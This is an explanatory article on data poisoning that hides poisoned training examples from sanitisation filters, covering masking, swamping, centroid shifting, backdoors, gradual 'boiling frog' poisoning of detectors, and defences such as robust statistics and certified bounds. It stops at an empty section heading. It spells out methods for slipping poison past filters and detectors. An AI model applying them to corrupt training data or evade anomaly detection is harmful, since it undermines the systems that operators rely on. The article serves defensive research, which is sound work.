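# Data poisoning that hides poisoned examples from sanitisation filters, and the defences against it

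## What is data poisoning, and how does a filter try to remove it?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A spam detector, for instance, learns from emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate, so anyone who can add emails to that training set can influence what the detector later lets through. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers attacked a program that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam detectors followed in 2008.

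A common defence is a sanitisation filter, which scores the training examples for suspicion and removes the most suspicious ones before the defender trains the final model. The idea goes back to Cretu and colleagues in 2008. The filter can fail when the attacker knows it and can place poisoned examples so that they make one another look normal, an effect statisticians call masking.

### How outsiders reach the training data

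Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that an attacker may need only a user account to poison a system that trains on user submissions. They assume the attacker can add data points but not change existing ones. This is realistic because companies continually collect new product reviews and insurance claims, whereas changing stored records would require breaking into the system first. Security software is similarly exposed because its makers often gather malware from honeypots (machines left vulnerable on purpose) or from VirusTotal, an online service that collects suspicious files. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, note that labelling errors are frequent there.

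Attackers can also poison data from the open web without having to guess which pages a developer will collect. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed two ways to do this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. The first exploits very large image collections that are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, so that each user downloads the images afresh. Anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list controls what later users download from it. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a widely used collection of this type. That is roughly 40,000 images, though not their captions, which the list fixes. The second way exploits Wikipedia's periodic snapshots, which copy articles in a predictable order. A malicious edit made just before an article is copied stays in the snapshot even if a moderator reverts it minutes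 later. Six of the ten datasets in the study have since adopted integrity checks, which let users verify that a download matches what the maintainer originally saw.

In 2023 these researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of that size. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, count two smaller cases as poisoning: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists who submitted mislabelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a more organised attempt that began in January 2026, a project that supplies website owners with faulty computer code to feed to AI companies' crawlers. Landymore leaves open whether many sites will join and whether the companies can simply filter out the code.

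### What the attacker wants

Cinà and colleagues illustrate the kinds of poisoning with a classifier that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs. In an *availability attack*, also called an indiscriminate attack, the attacker tries to lower overall accuracy by adding training points that tilt the boundary between the two classes until the classifier misreads many ordinary signs. In a *targeted attack*, the attacker wants the classifier to misread only a few chosen inputs, such as one particular photograph of a stop sign, and to work normally on everything else.

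A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The standard example is BadNets (2017), described in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The attacker stamps a small patch on a few training images and changes their labels to a class of the attacker's choosing. The model learns to associate the patch with that class and assigns nearly any image with the patch to it, but still classifies normal images about as well as before. Unlike the other attacks, a backdoor also requires the attacker to control some inputs when the model is in use, so that they contain the trigger.

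An attack's aim affects how soon the defender notices it. An availability attack lowers overall accuracy, which most operators monitor, while targeted attacks and backdoors barely change it.

An attacker who mislabels examples leaves a visible inconsistency, but in a *clean-label attack* every poisoned example keeps its correct label and differs from an unpoisoned one only by a small perturbation. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned examples of this type. Inspection by eye is therefore a weak safeguard, even when a dataset is small enough to read through.

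### The filter in four steps

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes defences that act before, during or after training. Sanitisation filters act before training. They are based on the idea that poisoned points that closely resemble clean ones should do little to change the model, so an effective attacker will have to use points that look different, and the defender can search for those.

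Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, give the procedure in a form that covers most filters of this type. The defender receives a combined dataset $D$, made up of clean and poisoned points with nothing to mark which is which. Each point is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a list of numbers, such as word counts or pixel values, and $y$ is the label. The defender then

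1. computes reference statistics from all of $D$, such as the average of each class;
2. uses them to give every point a score $s(x, y)$, with higher scores for more abnormal points;
3. discards the points whose score lies above a threshold;
4. trains the final model on the rest.

In their experiments, Koh and colleagues set the threshold to remove 5% of each class and let the attacker add poisoned points equal to at most 3% of the clean set. The ratio of poisoned to clean points is the poison fraction, ε. (Some authors divide by the combined set instead. This makes little difference at 3%, but 30% of the clean set is only 23% of the combined one.) With 1,000 clean points in two equal classes, the attacker can add 30 points and the filter then removes about 51. If the attacker divides the poison evenly between the classes, the filter removes enough points to take out all of it, so any poison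 that survives does so because clean points received higher scores.

The filter computes its reference statistics from $D$, which already contains the poison. The attacker therefore influences both the standard of normality and the points that the filter measures against it. A defender with a large dataset that is certainly clean could avoid this, but could also just train on that dataset.

Steinhardt and colleagues distinguish *data-dependent* filters, which compute their statistics from the combined clean and poisoned data, from *fixed* filters, which the poison cannot affect. A fixed filter might, for example, admit only documents made up of approved words. Paudice and colleagues fit their filter on a small set of trusted examples, and warn that the attacker can poison the filter too if that trust is misplaced. Han and colleagues report an earlier test of five defences that depend on a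 clean reference set. Performance collapsed once less than 1% of the set was poisoned, and for one defence, a single poisoned image among 100 pushed it below random guessing.

### Five standard filters

Koh and colleagues test five filters, which differ only in the statistics they compute and how they turn those into a score. The centroid of class $y$, written $\mu_y$, is the average of all points in $D$ with that label, and the centroids of the two classes are $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$.

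The **L2 filter** removes points that lie far from the centroid of their own class:

$$s(x,y) = \lVert x - \mu_y \rVert_2$$

This treats every direction alike, although most directions may have nothing to do with telling the classes apart. The **slab filter** measures distance only along the line that joins the two centroids:

$$s(x,y) = \left| (\mu_+ - \mu_-)^\top (x - \mu_y) \right|$$

Suppose the centroids of the two classes lie at (0, 0) and (10, 0). A point at (0, 8) with the first class's label has an L2 score of 8, but its slab score is 0 because none of that distance is along the line between the centroids. A point at (6, 0) with the same label has a lower L2 score, 6, but a higher slab score, 60, because the slab formula multiplies the distance along that line by the gap between the centroids. The two filters therefore rank these points in opposite order.

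For the **loss filter** the defender first trains a model on all of $D$, with no filtering, and then removes the points that this model fits worst. If $\hat\theta_D$ stands for the parameters of that preliminary model and $\ell$ for the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, then

$$s(x,y) = \ell(\hat\theta_D;\, x, y)$$

For a linear classifier this works much like the slab filter, except that training picks the relevant direction.

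The **SVD filter** takes its name from singular value decomposition, a method for finding the few directions that together reproduce a dataset best. Clean data often lie close to the subspace which those directions span, and the filter removes points that stick out of it. With the chosen directions as the columns of a matrix $V$, the score is the length of whatever part of $x$ they fail to capture:

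$$s(x,y) = \lVert (I - VV^\top)\,x \rVert_2$$

Koh and colleagues use the fewest directions that bring the approximation error down to 5%. The formula does not use the label.

Finally, the **k-NN filter** removes points that have no close company. Its score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k = 5$ in these experiments. If $x_{(k)}$ is that neighbour,

$$s(x,y) = \lVert x - x_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

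The filter computes no averages here. Its reference statistics are simply the whole dataset, poison included.

### How to tell whether a filter works

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 clean points and 300 poisoned ones that carry a backdoor, and a filter removes 5% of the whole set.

| | Poisoned points | Clean points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 240 | 275 | 515 |
| Kept | 60 | 9,725 | 9,785 |
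| Total | 300 | 10,000 | 10,300 |

*Poison recall* is the share of poisoned points that the filter removes, here 240 of 300, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of clean points that it removes by mistake, 275 of 10,000, or 2.75%. Neither figure gives the harm that remains. For that the defender has to train a model on the 9,785 surviving points and try the attack on it. If the model gives the attacker's label to 150 out of 200 test images that carry the trigger, the *attack success rate* is 75%. (For an availability attack, researchers usually report the rise in ordinary test error.)

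A filter can easily have 80% recall while the attack still succeeds 75% of the time, because some attacks need very little poison. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues cite attacks on large uncurated datasets that work when only 0.001% of the data is poisoned. In the invented case, the poison that survives filtering makes up 0.6% of the training set, about 600 times that share.

The false positive rate matters because a filter can always catch more poison by discarding more data. Han and colleagues compare defences on this trade-off. Against targeted clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned examples, held attack success to 5% or less and discarded under 2% of the data. It needs a few examples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned, which many defenders won't have. In their backdoor tests, the only rival method with a significantly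 lower attack success rate than theirs discarded so much data that the final model's accuracy fell below 50%.

### Why assume that the attacker knows the filter?

Simple filters work very well against attackers who ignore them. Paudice and colleagues added 40 poisoned emails to the 200 used to train a spam detector, which raised its test error from 11.2% to 19.5%. A nearest-neighbour filter fitted on 200 trusted emails brought the error down to 11.4%, the same as when they filtered unpoisoned training data. The attack was designed only to maximise damage, so its poisoned emails lay far from any genuine email. Koh and colleagues likewise found that none of the existing attacks they tried got past their five filters.

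That is weak evidence of security, since a real attacker can adapt. Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs' principle, from 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies this principle to defences against inputs that an attacker manipulates after training. Steinhardt and colleagues apply it to poisoning, and add that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details of a defence anyway. The principle is also practical, because a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker will withstand an ignorant one, while the reverse does not follow.

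The principle allows small secrets, just as a cipher can be public while its key stays secret. The defender must be able to replace such a secret easily if it leaks, and the attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Random choices that the defender makes afresh can meet both conditions, but the filter's formula does not.

Koh and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set, as well as the formula. They concede that a real attacker may lack some of this knowledge. Knowledge of the test set is the easiest assumption to defend, since an attacker who wants particular inputs misclassified has chosen those inputs. Knowledge of the clean data is harder to justify. An outsider who adds reviews to a shop's database will rarely see the other reviews, and so can't compute the class centroids exactly or know where the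 threshold will fall.

Cinà and colleagues find that most poisoning attacks without inside knowledge rely on a surrogate model. The attacker collects similar data, trains the surrogate on it, designs the poison against that model and hopes that it transfers to the real one. How much less effective the attack becomes depends on how good the surrogate is. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) warns that tests which overestimate the attacker give an inaccurate picture of the threat to real systems. A filter that fails against an attacker who has seen every clean point has a weakness, but an outsider working from a surrogate may not be able to exploit it.

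## How can one poisoned point hide another?

Statisticians knew about this problem long before anyone trained a spam detector. Many tests for outliers, values that seem not to belong with the rest of a dataset, measure how far each value lies from the average. Several outliers together can distort the average and the usual measure of spread around it so much that they all pass. Statisticians call it *masking* when outliers make other outliers, or themselves as a group, look normal, and *swamping* when they make clean points look abnormal. Both help an attacker, because masking keeps poison in the dataset and swamping makes the filter remove clean data instead.

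### Where the two ideas come from

Fieller (1976), in *Some Problems Related to the Rejection of Outlying Observations*, discusses a natural procedure for cleaning data: test the most extreme value, reject it if it fails, and repeat until a value passes. If there are several outliers, they can inflate the estimate of the variance so much that even the most extreme one passes, and the procedure stops without removing anything. Fieller calls this masking and refers to discussions of such cases from 1936 and 1972. Testing several suspect values as a block can avoid masking, but Fieller identified the opposite danger, which he called swamping, where one outlier far enough from the rest makes the whole block fail, including values that are not outliers.

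Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) give an example of each in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*. For masking, they use ten numbers, eight of them between 2.1 and 2.6 and the other two 8.2 and 8.3. A popular rule flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean, but the two obvious outliers score only 1.87 and 1.91. With ten numbers, no score can exceed 2.85, so the rule can never flag anything. A formal test designed for a single outlier also fails to flag 8.3, because its score of 1.91 is below the critical value of 2.29. Once 8.3 is removed, the same test easily detects 8.2.

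One example of swamping uses 11 measurements of the strength of gear teeth. The lowest, 1958, is far below the rest, but the second lowest, 2185, is unremarkable. An engineer who suspects these two values and tests them together will reject both.

### A worked example

Suppose the clean data are the 20 values ±0.1, ±0.2, ±0.3, ±0.5, ±0.6, ±0.8, ±1.1, ±1.2, ±1.4 and ±2.0, which have mean 0 and variance 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The defender computes the mean and standard deviation from all the values, including any that an attacker has added, and flags any value more than 3 standard deviations from the mean.

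Suppose the attacker adds a single value of 10. The mean of the 21 values is 10/21, or about 0.48. Their variance is (20 + 100)/21 − 0.48², or about 5.49, so the standard deviation is about 2.34. The added value scores (10 − 0.48)/2.34, or about 4.1, and the rule flags it.

Now suppose the attacker adds four values of 10. The mean rises to 40/24, or 1.67. The variance is (20 + 400)/24 − 1.67², about 14.7, and the standard deviation is 3.84. Each added value scores (10 − 1.67)/3.84, or about 2.2, so the rule flags none of them. The mean has moved towards the poison, but most of the drop in the score comes from the larger standard deviation.

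| Values of 10 added | Mean | Standard deviation | Score of each 10 | Score from median and MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 2.34 | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 3.03 | 3.0 (just above 3) | 7.8 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 3.49 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 3.84 | 2.2 | 7.3 |

The last column uses a score that Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend instead. It replaces the mean with the median $\tilde{x}$, the middle value, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the distances from $\tilde{x}$:

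$$M = \frac{0.6745\,(x-\tilde{x})}{\text{MAD}}$$

The constant, 0.6745, puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve, and the handbook suggests a cut-off of 3.5. With four tens, the median is 0.25, halfway between the clean values 0.2 and 0.3, and each ten lies 9.75 from it. The median of all 24 distances is 0.90, so each ten scores 0.6745 × 9.75/0.90, or about 7.3, and the defender catches all four. The most extreme clean value, −2.0, has an absolute score of only 1.7.

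The median resists outliers because it depends on the order of values, not their size. Four high values can move it a couple of places up the sorted list, whether they are tens or millions. Statisticians measure this resistance by the *breakdown point*, the largest share of the data that can take arbitrary values without sending the estimate to infinity. It is close to 50% for the median and the MAD, and zero for the mean and the standard deviation.

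With the original rule, moving the poison further out doesn't expose it either. If there are $n$ clean values with mean 0 and variance 1, and $m$ added values that all equal $a$, each added value scores

$$z = a\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+m+ma^2}}$$

As $a$ grows, this approaches $\sqrt{n/m}$. With four poisoned values among 20 clean ones, the limit is about 2.24, so four values of one million each would also pass.

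The same formula shows that this kind of masking takes a lot of poison. Four values added to 20 clean ones equal 20% of the clean set, and to evade the rule at any distance the attacker needs poison equal to at least a ninth of the clean set, about 11%. At the 3% that Koh and colleagues allow, the limit is 5.8, so the rule catches distant poison easily. The attacker can then place the poison only about 3.6 standard deviations out instead of 3.

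A larger standard deviation also doesn't protect the poison from a filter that removes a fixed share of the data, as the five filters of Koh and colleagues do. The four tens still have the highest scores, so the filter still removes them first. To survive, the poison has to rank below some clean points, which requires swamping. Suppose the defender removes only the value furthest from the mean. If the attacker adds a single value of 2.9, it lies 2.76 from the new mean, further than any clean value, and the defender removes it. If the attacker adds four values of 2.9, the mean moves to 0.48. The poisoned values are now 2.42 from the mean and the clean value −2.0 is 2.48 from it, so the defender removes the clean value and keeps all four poisoned ones.

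Real training data have many features per example, so the usual outlier score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean while accounting for how the features vary together. This score also suffers from masking, as *Some Perspectives on Multivariate Outlier Detection* points out. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) compares several tests on 2,000 simulated samples for each arrangement of outliers, and finds that masking is worse when the outliers form a dense cluster than when they are spread out. Tests built on robust statistics were less prone to it.

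### Why testing one point at a time fails

A defender might measure a point's effect on the model instead of how unusual the point looks. The most direct way is to delete the point, retrain the model and see how much the model changes, which statisticians call a leave-one-out test. Poison has to change the model to do harm, so the test seems hard to evade.

One poisoned point can hide another when both cause the same error and the defender tests training examples by deleting them one at a time. For example, a classifier might give each new input the label of the nearest training example. An attacker who wants it to misclassify a photograph can add two copies of that photograph to the training data, both with the same wrong label. If the defender deletes either copy, the classifier still gives the wrong label because the other copy remains. Each copy therefore has a measured effect of zero,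 even though together they cause the error.

Retraining once for every point is too slow for large models, so researchers often use an *influence function*, a formula that estimates the effect of a deletion from the model already trained. To estimate the effect of a group they usually add up the individual estimates. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, show that this can go badly wrong even in linear regression, where a program fits a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) to data. Their result depends on a point's *leverage* $h$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the fitted value at that point depends on the point's own label. Points far from the rest have high leverage. Let $v$ be the influence estimate for a point that occurs $c$ times in the data. Deleting one copy actually changes the prediction by $v/(1-h)$, and deleting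 all of them changes it by $cv/(1-ch)$. The ratio between the two is

$$\frac{\text{effect of deleting all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of deleting one}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

The ratio is always larger than $c$, the value it would have if the effects added up. For two copies with a leverage of 0.1 each, it is 2.25, which is close enough to 2 that a defender might ignore the difference. For two copies with a leverage of 0.49 each, it is 51. As $h$ approaches $1/c$, the ratio grows without limit. Hu and colleagues expect clusters of similar points to behave in much the same way, so removing exact duplicates would not solve the problem.

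In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 points with a downward trend and added 10 outliers far to the right and higher up. The line fitted to all 1,010 points has a slope of 0.52, but without the outliers the slope is −0.99. They then tried two methods that score every point separately and add up the ten highest scores. Both methods wrongly predicted that no deletion of ten points would reverse the slope. Both also chose a mixture of outliers and ordinary points to delete, and deleting those ten did not reverse it. One of the methods used the exact effect of each single deletion, so its error came entirely from adding those effects together.

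Two points are provably enough for one to hide the other. Suppose a line has to pass through the origin, and two points lie close together, far out along a slope of 1. The further out they are, the less the slope changes when either one is deleted, with the change approaching zero. Deleting both returns the slope to the value the other data give. If that value is −1, deleting both changes the slope by 2, while the sum of the two individual changes is close to 0.

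Swamping also affects these tests. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) examines a leave-one-out measure that should wrongly flag only about 5% of ordinary points. In simulations with strong swamping, it flagged nearly all of them.

A filter could instead test groups of points, but there are far too many groups to test them all. Huang and colleagues mention a trial of small loans in which deleting 15 of more than 16,500 households reverses the conclusion. Trying every set of 16 households, at one second per set, would take over $10^{46}$ years.

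A remedy that takes less computation is to delete the most suspicious point, recompute all the scores and repeat. In the worked example, the table read from the bottom up shows the score of the remaining tens rising from 2.2 to 2.5, 3.0 and finally 4.1 as the defender removes them one by one. The defender has to keep going even though the early scores look harmless. NIST's *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers* gives an example with 54 measurements. The most extreme value scores 3.118, below the critical value of 3.158, so a defender who stopped there would find no outliers. The second value is also below its critical value, but the third scores 3.179, above its critical value of 3.143, so all three count as outliers. The procedure requires an upper limit on the number of outliers, which Iglewicz and Hoaglin advise setting generously because a limit that is too low can bring the masking back.

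For influence scores, deleting the most influential point, retraining the model and rescoring the rest works better than adding up the scores of individual points. This procedure found exactly the ten outliers in an experiment by Huang and colleagues. In tests by Hu and colleagues, it beat one-pass scoring on every dataset, including one where the model was a small neural network for reading handwritten digits. But if the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential group, the procedure goes wrong at its first step and never recovers. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen with clusters of identical points, which are easy for an attacker to make. When the exact version of the procedure may delete more than one point, Huang and colleagues found only contrived datasets that defeat it, but an attacker can contrive the data. Retraining after each deletion would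 also take a lot of computation for a large network.

### How poisoned points help one another

Masking is accidental in ordinary statistics but can be deliberate in computer security, as Zohrevand and Glässer (2019) note in *Should I Raise the Red Flag?*, a survey of intrusion detection systems. They describe an attacker who knows that a detector updates its threshold as data come in. The attacker feeds it slightly unusual but still acceptable events until the threshold has moved far enough for the real attack to pass.

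Poisoned training points can help one another in at least five ways:

- They can stand close together. In a tight cluster of six, every point passes the k-NN filter with $k = 5$ thanks to the other five, however far the cluster lies from the clean data.
- They can shift the reference statistics, as the four values of 2.9 do in the example above.
- In a backdoor attack, some of them can be cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct label. The trigger then no longer always comes with the attacker's label, which makes the payload samples (those that carry both) harder to pick out.
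- They can use up the filter's removal quota. If a filter removes a fixed share of the data, conspicuous decoys can fill that share while less conspicuous poison stays in.
- They can cancel one another's effect on the model, so that a model trained on all of them behaves normally. The harm appears once someone removes the points that were holding it back.

These mechanisms need very different amounts of poison. The cluster of six works equally well among a thousand clean points or a million, because the k-NN filter uses only a point's nearest neighbours. The number of points needed to shift an average grows with the dataset.

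Koh and colleagues mention in a footnote that an attacker might also place poison so that the filter discards particularly useful clean points, leaving the defender to learn a bad model from the rest. This would be deliberate swamping, and the damage would come partly from the missing data. They leave this attack out of their analysis and note that the omission favours the defender.

Some poison is hard to find simply because each point resembles clean data, as most clean-label images do. Poisoned points hide one another if the defender would have caught each one without the others. A single 10 among the 20 clean values scores 4.1 and fails, so when four tens pass, they pass because they are together. A single 2.5 scores 2.1 and passes without help. An attack can also combine the two methods, using points that each stay within the filter's limits and lie close together.

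When poisoned points depend on one another to stay hidden, the defender can try to break that dependence, for instance by using a median instead of a mean or by recomputing the scores after each removal. Neither step would expose the single value of 2.5, because a clean value could just as well be that far from the mean.

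## Can an attacker corrupt the averages a filter relies on?

Several standard filters score each point by its distance from an average that includes the poison. An attacker can add enough poisoned points to pull the average towards them, so that the filter accepts points it would normally reject. When only a few per cent of the data is poisoned, the average barely moves, but at 30% the attacker can defeat filters that would otherwise work well.

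### How far the poison can move one average

Suppose the clean examples of one class have a mean of 0 on some feature, and the filter accepts any example within 3 of the mean it measures. The attacker places poisoned points at $x$, and they make up a fraction ε of the class, counting clean and poisoned points together. The measured mean is then $\varepsilon x$, and each poisoned point lies $x - \varepsilon x$ from it. The filter accepts the poison as long as

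$$x \le \frac{3}{1-\varepsilon}$$

When 3% of the data is poisoned, the filter accepts points up to a distance of 3.09, hardly more than the 3 that a single point could reach. When 30% is poisoned, the limit rises to 4.29.

The attacker can do somewhat better by putting all the poison in one class. If the two classes are equal in size and the poison amounts to 30% of the whole clean set, it amounts to 60% of the clean points in that class, and the limit rises to 4.8.

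Points that fail the filter can also move the mean, because the filter computes it before removing anything. If 1% of the class lies at 300, the mean moves to 3 and the filter accepts everything between 0 and 6. It discards the points at 300, but the shifted mean lets other poison through at 6. A defender should notice this attack, because the filter also discards roughly half the clean points, those below 0. The attack is also impossible where the features have a fixed range, as pixel values do.

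### What happens with true and with measured averages

Steinhardt and colleagues measured how much less effective a filter is when it computes its averages from poisoned data. They combined the L2 filter with the slab filter and trained a linear classifier, a support vector machine, on the data that passed. They compared a version of the filter that used the true class centroids, which no real defender knows, with one that used centroids computed from the clean and poisoned data together.

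The experiments used two sets of images. MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 training images of handwritten ones and sevens. Dogfish has 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 features from an existing neural network. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 30% of the clean set.

| Test error with 30% poison | MNIST-1-7 | Dogfish |
|---|---|---|
| True centroids, worst attack tested | at most 4% | at most 4% |
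| True centroids, certified limit for any attack | 7% | 10% |
| Measured centroids, worst attack found | 40% | 22% |

Without poison, the error was about 1% on both datasets. The attack raised the digit classifier's error to 40%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two equally sized classes.

The certified limits matter because a filter that survives every attack someone has tried may still fail against the next one. To calculate a limit, Steinhardt and colleagues take any model $\theta$ and compute

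$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}L(\theta; D_c) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

Here $D_c$ is the clean data, $n$ is the number of clean points, $L$ is the total loss on them, and $F$ is the set of points the filter would accept. The first term is the model's average loss on clean data. The second is the amount of poison multiplied by the model's loss on the worst point the attacker could get past the filter.

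Training minimises total loss, so whatever the attacker adds, the trained model's total loss can't exceed that of $\theta$. Loss is never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data alone can't exceed $U(\theta)$. So if at least one model fits the clean data well and doesn't badly misfit any point in $F$, no attack that passes the filter can do much harm. In these experiments, every misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so a limit of 0.07 on the average loss also limits the error to 7%.

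To find a low limit on the damage, the algorithm repeatedly picks the point that the current model fits worst among those the filter would accept, then adjusts the model to fit it better. The points it picks also form a real attack. When the filter used the true centroids, this attack did nearly as much damage as the limit allowed on both image datasets, so the limit was at most slightly too pessimistic. An attack that copied clean points and gave them the wrong label did far less damage.

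The certificates assume that loss on the clean training data is close to loss on new data, and that the clean points the filter discards make little difference to the model. The proof also requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks. Calculating a certificate requires the clean data, so a defender can compare filter designs on known datasets but cannot certify a model trained on data of unknown quality.

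Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both datasets with measured centroids, for poison up to 5% of the clean set. This certificate is weaker, partly because the set $F$ now depends on the poison and the algorithm has to search for the worst case by random sampling. It also covers only attacks in which every poisoned point passes the filter, which excludes points like those at 300 in the example that move the average and are then discarded.

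### How the poison turns the slab

In the one-dimensional example, the attacker only moves the limit from 3 to 4.29, which is too small a gain to explain an error of 40%. In more dimensions, the attacker can also change the direction in which the slab filter measures distance. The filter measures along the line between the two class centroids, so pushing one centroid sideways turns that line.

Suppose the clean centroids are again (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the filter accepts slab scores up to 30. A point of the first class can then lie up to 3 units from its centroid, measured along the line between the centroids. The attacker wants to place points with the first class's label at (12, 16), beyond the other class's centroid. With the true centroids, their slab score would be 120.

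If the poison makes up 30% of the first class, it moves that class's centroid to (3.6, 4.8). The line from the new centroid to (10, 0) is then perpendicular to the line from the new centroid to the poison. Every poisoned point therefore has a slab score of 0, the most normal score possible.

The L2 filter measures distance in every direction, so it should still catch the poison, but moving the centroid has also reduced the poison's L2 score from 20 to 14. A limit of 14 would be very loose in two dimensions. In data with hundreds of features, clean points often lie far from their centroid in directions unrelated to the classes, and the defender has to set a wide limit to keep them.

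With 3% poison in the class and the same limits of 14 and 30, the poison can reach only 3.7 along the original line. To turn the line further, the attacker would have to move the points so far out that the L2 filter would catch them.

The attack that Steinhardt and colleagues found on MNIST-1-7 places almost all the poison at one location, far on the other side of the opposite class's centroid. This turns the slab until the filter accepts that location.

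Koh and colleagues limit the attacker to 3% of the data because a real attacker might control only a small share. This amount of poison barely changes a filter based on class centroids, so they search for harmful points that the filter would accept even if it stayed the same.

### Gradual poisoning

Many detectors keep learning after deployment because the data they monitor change. The operator periodically retrains the detector on recent data, usually leaving out anything the detector flagged. An attacker can exploit this retraining to move the reference statistics in small steps, as Zohrevand and Glässer describe.

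In the one-dimensional example, a detector fitted to clean data would reject a first batch of poison at 4.29. Suppose the attacker instead makes 30% of each new batch poison and places it as far out as the current detector allows. The first poison goes in at 3 and moves the mean to 0.9, so the second can go in at 3.9 and the third at 4.17. Later poison moves out by smaller and smaller steps towards 4.29, the same limit as before, but every poisoned point passes the test that applies when it arrives.

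*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied this kind of attack on a detector for internet backbone networks. The detector uses principal component analysis to find the few directions in which the data vary most. It treats variation in those directions as normal and raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from them, much as the SVD filter does. An attacker who plans to flood a victim with traffic along one route first sends extra traffic along it at irregular volumes, so that the detector learns to treat large variation there as normal.

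The researchers used traffic records from Abilene, an American research network with 12 hubs, and retrained the detector weekly. Without poisoning it missed 3.67% of simulated floods. They then tried attackers with different amounts of information:

- An attacker who could see only the traffic entering at one hub added more whenever traffic there was already high. Raising the average traffic on the affected links by 10% increased the miss rate to 28%.
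- An attacker who knew all traffic on the network, including future traffic, reached 38% with the same increase. Rubinstein and colleagues consider this attacker unrealistic and included it to find the limits of the method.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), a shorter paper by the same group from the year before, measured a rise from 4% to 24% for the same 10%. It also found that using more directions did not improve the detector.

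These attacks took place within a single week. In a Boiling Frog attack, the attacker starts with very little extra traffic and increases it every week. When the average traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed over 70%. To make the detector miss 50% of floods within one week, the attacker had to raise traffic by about 18%.

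The detector's rejections show that earlier poison masked later poison by making it look normal. At 15% growth, the detector initially discarded a large share of the extra traffic as anomalous. After about a month, that share had fallen to around 5%, the same as for slower attacks, although the attacker was by then sending much more traffic.

This multi-week experiment used artificial traffic modelled on one real week. The six months of real records varied so much that the detector worked inconsistently from week to week even without an attacker. The artificial traffic was an easy case, so the detector's failure on it is stronger evidence of weakness, but the experiment doesn't show how well an attacker could time the steps on a real network.

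### A harder target: industrial control systems

Data from physical processes may be harder to poison gradually, because the measurements constrain one another. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested this on records from a small research water treatment plant in Singapore. Their detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the sensor readings and then reconstructs them. It raises an alarm when the reconstruction differs too much from the readings, and the operator retrains it only on data that raised no alarm. The attacker knows everything about the detector and controls one sensor. For example, they may want a water-level sensor to report that a tank is almost empty, so that the tank overflows.

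The researchers took ten attacks from the plant's records and tried to use poisoned data to hide them from the detector. They succeeded with four, and only after reducing the size of the false readings. One of those four was then small enough to evade the detector without any poison. Adding two related sensors to the detector blocked the other three, and halving the alarm threshold blocked the remaining one. An attacker who falsifies the water level but not the flow into the tank creates a mismatch that the detector can learn to recognise.

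Ten months later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) reported a less reassuring result in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. They simulated seven attacks on normal plant data because the records do not contain the true readings during the original attacks. When the detector examined two consecutive readings at a time, moving the false reading step by step towards its target hid all seven attacks, in several cases after a single poisoned sequence. The same method still hid six when the detector examined 10 to 30 readings at a time.

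The detector's settings strongly affected how hard it was to poison. For one attack, the number of poisoned sequences needed rose from 1 to 15 as the window grew from 2 to 30 readings. Lower thresholds also made poisoning harder, and the researchers could reduce theirs from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms on this dataset. On artificial signals, with no limit on time, they could make the detector accept almost any attack, but they often needed several times as much poison as original training data.

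The question remains open in other areas where data change. Malware evolves, so security companies use drift detectors to notice when new samples no longer resemble their classifiers' training data. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) study how poisoning affects those detectors.

### Would slower updating help?

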